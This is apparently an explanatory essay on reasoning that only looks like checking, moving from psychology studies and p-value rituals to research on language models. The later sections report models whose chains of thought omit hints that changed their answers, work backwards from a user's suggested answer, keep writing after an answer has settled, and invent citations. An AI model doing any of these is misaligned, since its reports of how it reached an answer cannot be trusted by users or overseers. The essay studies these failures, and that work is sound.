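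The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for film plots, facts such as capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may strengthen it, because people mistake what they could easily look up for what they know.

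Trying to explain a zip tests whether people know how it works, since somebody who knew the mechanism could explain it and keep their high rating. But other experiments raise doubts about what this test shows. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people first rate how well they know what a device does, and only later think about how its parts work. They tested 83 students and told some from the start to rate how well they knew the physical workings. Among these students, the illusion disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for a zip.

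Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people's confidence that they understood zips also fell after they had tried to explain a different device, such as a helicopter. In an experiment with 327 people, ratings fell about half as much among those who had only copied out a description of a room. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from giving a second rating. Much of the rest may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in their knowledge.

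Some researchers hoped to use the illusion to soften political disagreement. A 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat this finding, both of which failed. In one of them, people admitted to understanding the policies less, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. If those positions had been based on their understanding, losing confidence in it should have made them more moderate. Many of the positions were probably based on values or loyalties that explaining a policy didn't affect.

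### Knowing the names of biases

Courses in critical thinking often try to prevent such errors by teaching their names. Students learn about confirmation bias (favouring evidence that suits what one already believes) and fallacies such as the straw man (attacking a weaker version of an opponent's argument). Knowing the names helps only if students also check their own reasoning for these errors.

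In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich described several well-known biases and asked participants how prone they and other people were to each. Participants tended to think other people were more biased, a tendency called the "bias blind spot". Those who did better on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots that were at least as large. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. Saying "I may be biased here" is therefore another outward sign of careful thought that anyone can add without checking their reasoning.

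Skill with numbers may also fail to protect people. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults invented results to interpret. One version was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The people who didn't use the cream did better, with 107 out of 128 (84 percent) improving, compared with 223 out of 298 (75 percent) of those who used it. It is easy to conclude instead that the cream works, because 223 is by far the largest number. As one would expect, participants who were good with numbers were more likely to avoid this mistake.

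Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Here, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed more than the least numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues propose that people accept the tempting answer if they like it and do the division if they don't. Similarly, the physicists in Feynman's story about Millikan looked harder for mistakes in unwelcome results.

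Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's politics affected their answers, but did not find that numerate people were affected most. A study of Western Europeans that used figures about immigration had a similar result. Ballarini and Sloman also found that when participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation, even if it contradicted their beliefs. So the evidence that people misread figures in ways that suit their politics is stronger than the evidence that numeracy makes this worse.

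People may also use the names of fallacies to dismiss their opponents. Yudkowsky warned about this in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), arguing that someone who knows many possible objections can always find one for an unwelcome claim. This is plausible, because several studies cited in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* found that people judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. Martin could dismiss a rival's story as an "appeal to authority" because it cites the council, and forget that his own story does too. To check the rival's story properly, he would need to ask how reliable the council is on road injuries. The studies cited above don't measure how often people misuse the labels this way.

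### The null ritual

Whole professions can teach a routine that only looks like checking. In *Mindless Statistics* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a "null ritual" that he says dominates much of social science. A researcher states a null hypothesis, such as that two groups don't differ, without saying what their own theory predicts. They calculate a p-value, and if it is below 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and accept their own theory. The final rule is to always do this, whatever the question.

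The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. For the town whose road injuries fell from 80 to 56 after it lowered the speed limit, the null hypothesis could be that each of the 136 injuries was equally likely to happen in either year, independently of the others. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 56, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.048. Since this is below 0.05, the council could announce a "statistically significant" fall.

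This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance the new limit worked. The calculation assumes that nothing changed, so it can't measure how likely that assumption is. That also depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand and how good the test is at detecting real effects. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, 10 of which are right. If the test detects 8 of those 10 and wrongly passes 5 percent of the other 90, there will be 12.5 significant results on average, and 4.5 of them, or 36 percent, will be wrong.

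The p-value also doesn't show whether the change came from the speed limit or from a rise in petrol prices. And the ritual doesn't include checking the figures. If the press office had made a mistake and the second year's total was really 65, the correct p-value would be about 0.24, but someone would have to check the casualty table to discover the mistake.

A 2002 survey by Haller and Krauss suggests how widespread misunderstandings of p-values are. They gave people in psychology departments at six German universities a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about what it meant, such as that the researcher now knew the probability that the null hypothesis was true. All 44 students accepted at least one statement. So did about 90 percent of the 39 academics who didn't teach statistics and 80 percent of the 30 people who did. Students can hardly learn to interpret p-values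 correctly from teachers who misread them, though the survey was small and limited to Germany.

In *Cargo-cult statistics and scientific crisis* (2018), the statisticians Philip Stark and Andrea Saltelli borrow Feynman's phrase to criticize the "ritualistic miming of statistics". They partly blame software that runs tests for people who don't understand them, and a system that rewards publication.

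Unlike the reasons given in the face experiment, a researcher's stated reason in the null ritual may be what produced the conclusion. The researcher may believe in an effect because the p-value was below 0.05, but that supports the conclusion much less than the researcher thinks. The ritual becomes rationalisation when somebody wants a particular conclusion and keeps trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A paper that reports only the significant test looks the same as one whose researcher ran a single test.

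### Reasoning as something people do together

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber have a more favourable explanation for much of this. In 2011 they pointed out that psychologists had studied how people reason but rarely why. Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, with speakers using it to persuade and listeners using it to decide whether to be persuaded.

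This theory would explain why people mostly look for arguments on their own side, since that is how one persuades others. It would also explain why they don't look very hard. According to Trouche and colleagues, a speaker can save effort by starting with a fairly weak argument and improving it if the listener objects. The listener has to be more careful, because accepting a bad argument could harm them. Someone reasoning alone also starts with weak arguments, but has no listener to object to them.

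The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 looks like a check, but no letter behind it could break the rule.

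In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, only 9 percent of students working alone solved the puzzle, but 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six did. The discussion itself must have helped, because groups that always adopted their best member's answer would have done much worse. If each student has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five has a 38 percent chance of including someone who can (1 − 0.91⁵), and a group of six has a 43 percent chance.

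Listeners also seem able to judge an argument separately from the person who makes it. In a reply to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source didn't seem to affect how they rated the arguments. But Mercier and Sperber expect people to try harder to understand someone they respect, so people may never properly consider a good argument from an opponent they despise.

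Still, the card puzzle is an easy case for a group, because once somebody explains the 7, the others can see that it is right. An argument about housing policy rarely has such a clear answer. Listeners are also most careful when they disagree with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues cite research in which people who agreed with a conclusion were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. A group whose members all want the same result may therefore check the argument for it little better than one person would. Similarly, reviewers who learned the null ritual from the same textbooks may all approve the same mistake.

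None of these experiments shows that reasoning *evolved* for argument, because people could have the same strengths and weaknesses for other reasons. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber’s The Enigma of Reason*, notes that Mercier and Sperber accept the many findings about when individuals' reasoning fails, but argues that they are too negative about the older theories behind that research.

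Mercier and Sperber make a good case that people can check reasons, and that they do it best when the reasons are someone else's and they doubt the conclusion. That is grounds for trusting a good deal of human reasoning, but it gives little support to people's explanations of their own conclusions. If Martin's editor asks him why he believes the 30 percent figure, he may give a fluent argument that played no part in his coming to believe it. A colleague who suspects the figure is wrong is more likely than Martin to check it against the casualty table.

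## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer

A new conversation with a language model starts with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it, so researchers can repeat a question as if for the first time, which psychologists can't do with a person. Researchers can also change one detail of the question, cut a chain of thought short, alter a number in it, or record the model's internal activity while it writes. These methods let them test directly whether the written reasons had anything to do with the conclusion, whereas Martin's editor can only suspect that Martin's did not.

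### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the cues. Chen and colleagues tried this on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

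Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that somebody had got it by breaking into the answer key. Young counted a hint as working only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

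Overall, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not have consistently higher rates. The kind of hint mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged a hint presented as a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but one presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

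DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge probably used a broader definition of acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent on the same responses under a second method, which used a keyword search and then a panel of models for the unclear cases. So the exact rates aren't reliable, though by either method every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

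People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but answers are also much shorter than chains of thought and have to leave most things out.

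Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought, like any explanation in words, has to compress what happened inside the model. If it leaves out a hint, that may show only that it is incomplete. Ruth's page, for example, doesn't mention the press release that made her look at the casualty table, but it still gives her actual reasons.

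To test this, they ran the hint experiment on three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80 percent of the time. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so some of the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were still influencing the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 percent. They see this as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, but it is weak evidence. If each response had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for a group of 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent, and a reader normally sees just one response. For two less conspicuous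 kinds of hint, generating more responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written text from the part that bypasses it. Some of the effect passed through the text even when the text never mentioned the hint, which is good evidence that the text affects the answer. But a hint could lead a model to write one-sided steps in favour of option B, and those steps could then lead it to choose B. The steps would have helped produce the answer while hiding why the model chose those steps.

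### Working backwards from an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a case like this by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. The tracing showed that it had got this figure by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.)

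When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. But when the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it can work out, it took the root of 64 and got 8 whatever the user suggested. A reader would see much the same thing in both cases, a calculation followed by its result.

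The researchers chose these examples by hand and already had a good idea of what they would find, so the examples don't show how often models work backwards. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked at many more cases in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using three small models. They asked each question with and without a hint, to find out whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it anyway. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. For this they used only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

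Before the model had written a word, the probes did about as well as another model, GPT-5 nano, that had read the whole chain of thought. Once the text was finished, the probes did better. The hinted option was easy to read from the model's internal activity at the start, nearly impossible to read in the middle, and easier again near the end, as if the model were returning to the hint.

GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have caught more. But the results suggest that what a model will do with a hint is often fixed before it writes its explanation. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, the answer is often fixed before the model writes any reasoning.

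### Writing on after the answer has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point where a model's answer settles in prompts with no planted hint. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

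The researchers took the beginning of a chain of thought, up to some point, and tried to predict the model's final answer from it in three ways:

1. A probe read the model's internal activity up to that point. They had trained it on beginnings of random length, so that it would work anywhere in the text.
2. They cut off the rest of the text and made the same model choose an answer immediately.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the answer it had reached or replied that there wasn't one yet.

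They repeated this at successive points along the text. If the first two methods get the answer right long before the reader can, the model is engaged in performative reasoning, which means it keeps writing as if it were undecided after its answer has settled.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader only gradually caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved more nearly together. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of each method rose:

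| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, not in accuracy. If the probe's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points over the whole text and the reader's by 52, the figure would be roughly 0.42. A figure near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model settled on it.

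DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have used its written reasoning to answer the hard questions but produced it for show on the easy ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on the hard questions was still about half its figure on the easy ones. The result also depends on model size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could barely predict the answers to the MMLU questions at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. A question that is easy for a large model can be hard for a small one, which then needs the text more.

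One MMLU question given to DeepSeek-R1 was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the answer was above 90 percent before the model began to write. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. Another question was about a line of Python code. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the line means something else, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

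Boppana and colleagues asked whether phrases such as "wait" and sudden realisations were part of the performance. In the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90 percent confident from beginning to end, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a realisation in 2 percent of steps, compared with 4.5 percent in the rest. They write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, which is too strong because the rate only about doubles. But the difference is reasonable evidence that these moments often accompany real uncertainty.

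The timing within a response is much less clear. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the jumps. Changing the size of the window also altered the results considerably. So writing "wait" may sometimes cause a model to change its mind, but it may also reflect a change that has already happened.

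Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident would have saved 68 percent of its tokens and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. Most of the text after that point, though not all of it, made no difference to the answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model writes this extra text because the reward doesn't favor being brief or stating when it has settled on an answer.

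### Scoring a single step

A probe can show when an answer settles, but not which steps helped to settle it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured each step's effect on the answer by changing the steps, as a researcher could do with Qwen's 280 in the Countdown game.

For each step s, they make small random changes to its numbers, stop the model straight after it, and see how far the change affects the probability of the answer that the model originally gave. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of the two effects:

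TTS(s) = ½ ( |P₁ − P₁′| + |P₀ − P₀′| )

P₁ is the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps and s are intact, and P₁′ is the probability when only s is altered. P₀ and P₀′ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. The bars denote absolute values, because a model may also be following a step that leads it astray.

The second half of the formula accounts for steps that duplicate one another. If a model calculates the same total in two ways, corrupting the second calculation may not change the answer while the first is intact. When the first is corrupted too, the answer will depend on the second if the model uses it.

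Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.960 to 0.956 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.300 to 0.298 when they aren't. The score is ½(0.004 + 0.002), or 0.003. Zhao and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.005, so this step is decorative, meaning it has almost no causal effect on the answer. If the probability instead fell from 0.96 to 0.50 and from 0.70 to 0.20, the score would be ½(0.46 + 0.50), or 0.48, and the model would clearly be relying on the step.

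On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered, and most were ordinary intermediate calculations. In a smaller model that Zhao and colleagues examined more closely, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3.

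In some of the decorative steps, the model said it was checking its work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place. The model could have recovered the right answer from the check, but it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another example, the model used the check and answered correctly. This difference was visible only after the tampering, because in the original text both checks agreed with the steps before them.

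The score may still be too low for some steps, because it measures what happens if the model has to answer immediately. For example, deciding which quantity to call x may have little immediate effect on the answer, even though every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which is consistent with this concern. But when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy. This suggests the low-scoring steps were mostly dispensable, at least when the others remained.

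They then trained a model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on its own chains of thought after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent. The abstract gives the reduction in reasoning length as 66 percent, but in the results table the average fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The 66 percent appears to be the share that was left. Cutting a third of the text without losing accuracy is still a considerable saving.

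### Checks that only confirm

Many reasoning models reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and carry on. Kang, Deng and colleagues studied this in *First Try Matters* (2025), testing eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each possible answer in a chain of thought, and treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

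More than 90 percent of the reflections ended with the same answer or another equally correct one, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a careful person would do. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, it used 29.9 percent fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent.

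Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found much the same for checks on intermediate results. About 85 to 95 percent of them only confirmed what the model had already written. The researchers collected past checks and noted which had found a mistake. When a model began a new check, their program looked up similar ones and prompted the model to move on if those had nearly always been unnecessary. This cut token use by up to 20.3 percent with about the same accuracy.

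In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often write "wait" before a needless check when they could almost as easily have continued the solution. They blocked the word whenever a model gave it a low probability, which shortened the output of five models by 8.4 to 18.7 percent with little or no loss of accuracy.

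A real check changes nothing when the step is correct, so the fact that these checks seldom change anything doesn't show that they are empty. At the error rates assumed earlier, Ruth would pass 92 of every 100 claims, so on this measure she would look just like one of the models.

If a fraction e of the first answers are wrong, and a checker catches a fraction d of the errors and never raises a false alarm, then:

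share of checks that confirm = 1 − e × d

For Ruth, e is 0.1 and d is 0.8, which gives the 92 percent. A careless checker who caught only 16 percent of errors would also confirm 92 percent of the time if half the first answers were wrong. The share of confirmations depends as much on how good the first answers are as on how good the checking is. Skipping checks that similar cases had shown to be unnecessary saves tokens, but that saving doesn't prove the checks were empty either. Ruth could also save time by not checking sources that had always been right.

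Qwen3-8B got about 19 percent of the problems wrong when it stopped at its first answer and about 15 percent wrong when it could continue, so everything it wrote after the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors. That is a poor rate of correction, but it probably understates how many errors the model detected, since it may have detected that an answer was wrong without being able to find the right one.

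A model can also check its work and confirm a wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' example of needless checking, a model counts the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It writes "Wait, let me double-check my reasoning", and later arrives at 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct". But the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. The check repeated a calculation without catching that the 6 should have been a 2.

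The same caution applies to performative reasoning. A model may keep a settled answer through three rounds of comparing the options because the comparisons were sound. Zhao and colleagues had stronger evidence against the check they tampered with, because the model ignored it even when it would have corrected a mistake. A probe that predicts the same answer with high confidence throughout an unaltered chain of thought can't show that the model would ignore a correction.

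### Checks that catch some errors

When a model checks its work and finds no errors, researchers need to know whether the work was correct at that point to tell whether the check missed something. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, determined this for ten agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that point, and ran the official test on it. They could then compare the result with what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

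The agents checked their solutions 99.5 percent of the time, though the framework they ran in may have encouraged this. They detected only 61 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of the errors they detected. They were right 93 percent of the time when they reported an error, but when they found none, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time.

That last figure is so low partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. Suppose 31 out of 100 are right, which roughly fits the averages. The agents' checks would pass about 28 of the 31 right solutions and 27 of the 69 wrong ones. Passing would therefore be some evidence that a solution was right, but it would raise the chance only from 31 percent to about 51.

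These checks missed some bad solutions, but they weren't cargo-cult reasoning, because they usually came out differently when the solution was bad. The agents' work after their first complete solution raised their success rate by 25 percentage points on average, far more than reflection added in the mathematics studies. One reason may be that the first solutions left more room for improvement. Another is that an agent can run its program and see what happens, whereas a model rereading its own arithmetic has only its own text. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. The agent tries the script, finds that it uses the database's network address as its name, and fixes it.

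*When Verification Fails* (2026) suggests that models miss errors because they tend to check only the most conspicuous condition an answer has to meet. It argues that in most training tasks, finding some support for an answer is enough, so models get little practice at confirming that every condition holds. For instance, a program can give the right output on one example but still fail on an empty file.

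Even a weak check can help if the model acts on it. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved this for a simplified reasoner that checks each step and tries again whenever it rejects one. Let μ be the chance that a new step is right, a the chance that the check wrongly rejects a right step, and m the chance that it misses a wrong one. If the reasoner can retry as often as it likes, the chance that a step it finally accepts is right is:

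μ(1 − a) / [ μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)m ]

This is greater than μ whenever a + m is less than 1. A checker that approves everything has a = 0 and m = 1, so it does not help, and neither does one that accepts or rejects at random. But if 80 percent of new steps are right and the check has roughly the error rates of the computer agents, with a = 0.10 and m = 0.39, then about 90 percent of accepted steps will be right. Over five steps, the chance of making no mistake rises from 33 percent to about 60 percent.

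Real models may fall short of this, because the proof assumes that each retry is a fresh attempt, and a model can repeat its mistake. Yu and colleagues also trained tiny models to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Learning to check steps helped these models produce better steps in the first place. Reinforcement learning made them check themselves more often and raised their scores on familiar problems, but it didn't reliably reduce the errors in their checking.

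Training models directly on checking seems to work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after practising that task, and could judge other models' solutions too. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model test and repair a weaker model's solutions, then trained the weaker model on only the stronger model's part of the work. One model's success rate rose from 46 to 63 percent, compared with 55 percent when it learned from the stronger model's complete solutions. The most helpful demonstrations started from the kinds of mistakes the weaker model made.

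## Whether citations show that sources were checked

Readers often take a citation as a sign that the writer looked something up. Well before ChatGPT, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the reference numbers in medical writing might be mere "trappings of credibility". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* reprints a passage in which he wrote that the cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

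Those are different faults, and finding them requires different questions. For example, Martin cites the council's casualty table for his claim that road injuries fell by 30 percent.

1. *Does the source exist?* It wouldn't if the press office had made up the reference and the council had never published a table.
2. *Is it on the subject?* A table of parking fines wouldn't be.
3. *Does it support the sentence?* A table listing 80 injuries and then 65 is on the subject, but it supports a fall of 19 percent.
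4. *Did the author use it in reaching the claim?* If the table lists 80 and then 56, it supports Martin's sentence, but he got his figure from the press release. Ruth's identical citation passes on all four questions.

Searching for a source's title will usually show whether it exists. Someone has to open the source to find out whether it is relevant and supports the sentence that cites it. Even a close reading of the source and the text citing it may not show whether the author used the source, because that depends on what the author did.

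### References to papers nobody wrote

A language model working from memory produces references by predicting likely words, not by looking them up. Because references follow a strict format, the model can easily combine a real author's name, a plausible title and a well-known journal into a citation of a paper that nobody wrote. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports an early test on 42 topics in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent.

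Newer models still do this. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. They searched databases and the web for the closest real title, and counted a reference as invented if the two titles were 90 percent similar or less, which allows a long title to differ by a word or two. By this measure, the models invented between 14 and 95 percent of their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports lower rates for ten models, from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini (406 of 3,555 references) to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than most of the others, so it may have left out some uncertain ones.

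These rates depend on what counts as invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to papers that don't exist from citations to real papers with the wrong authors, year or journal. Comparing titles misses the second kind of error, since a real title with the wrong authors would pass. It can also count a real paper as invented if the model got the title wrong. The rates are also weak evidence of how often a model would invent citations if it searched the web before citing.

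Some invented references get into print. Xu and colleagues ran their title search on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers, published from 2020 to 2025 at eight conferences and other venues for AI and computer security. The search flagged 2,530 references, which a team of 16 spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent of the total. The share of affected papers averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025.

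Other counts at AI conferences are similar. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 percent, had at least one invented reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the 2024 and 2025 papers from three language technology conferences and their workshops. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

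The largest audit covers medicine. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, counts a reference as fabricated if its title matches no existing publication. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, an automated system checked 2.5 million articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected articles by the time of the audit.

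Fabricated references have quickly become more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. AI writing tools are probably the main reason for the increase, since the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as those tools were becoming common. Topaz and colleagues point out that fabricated references can also come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

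These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' rates, because the tests of models give the share of references that are invented, while the audits mostly give the share of papers with at least one invented reference. The average paper in Xu and colleagues' collection had about 39 references, and a single bad one was enough to include it in the 1.07 percent. Only about one reference in 3,000 was bad. Authors presumably found most of their references without a model, or caught the invented ones.

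Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the authors who responded, 41.5 percent admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7 percent of the reviewers said they didn't inspect references thoroughly. An invented reference is unusually clear evidence that the author didn't read the cited paper, because the paper doesn't exist.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

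A real source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 "quotations", meaning any claims credited to a source, in articles published from 1984 to 2022. Overall, 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong in some way.

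About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. The major error rate was 8.0 percent. In one early example, authors wrote that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. The minor error rate was 7.8 percent. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review had taken from another source.

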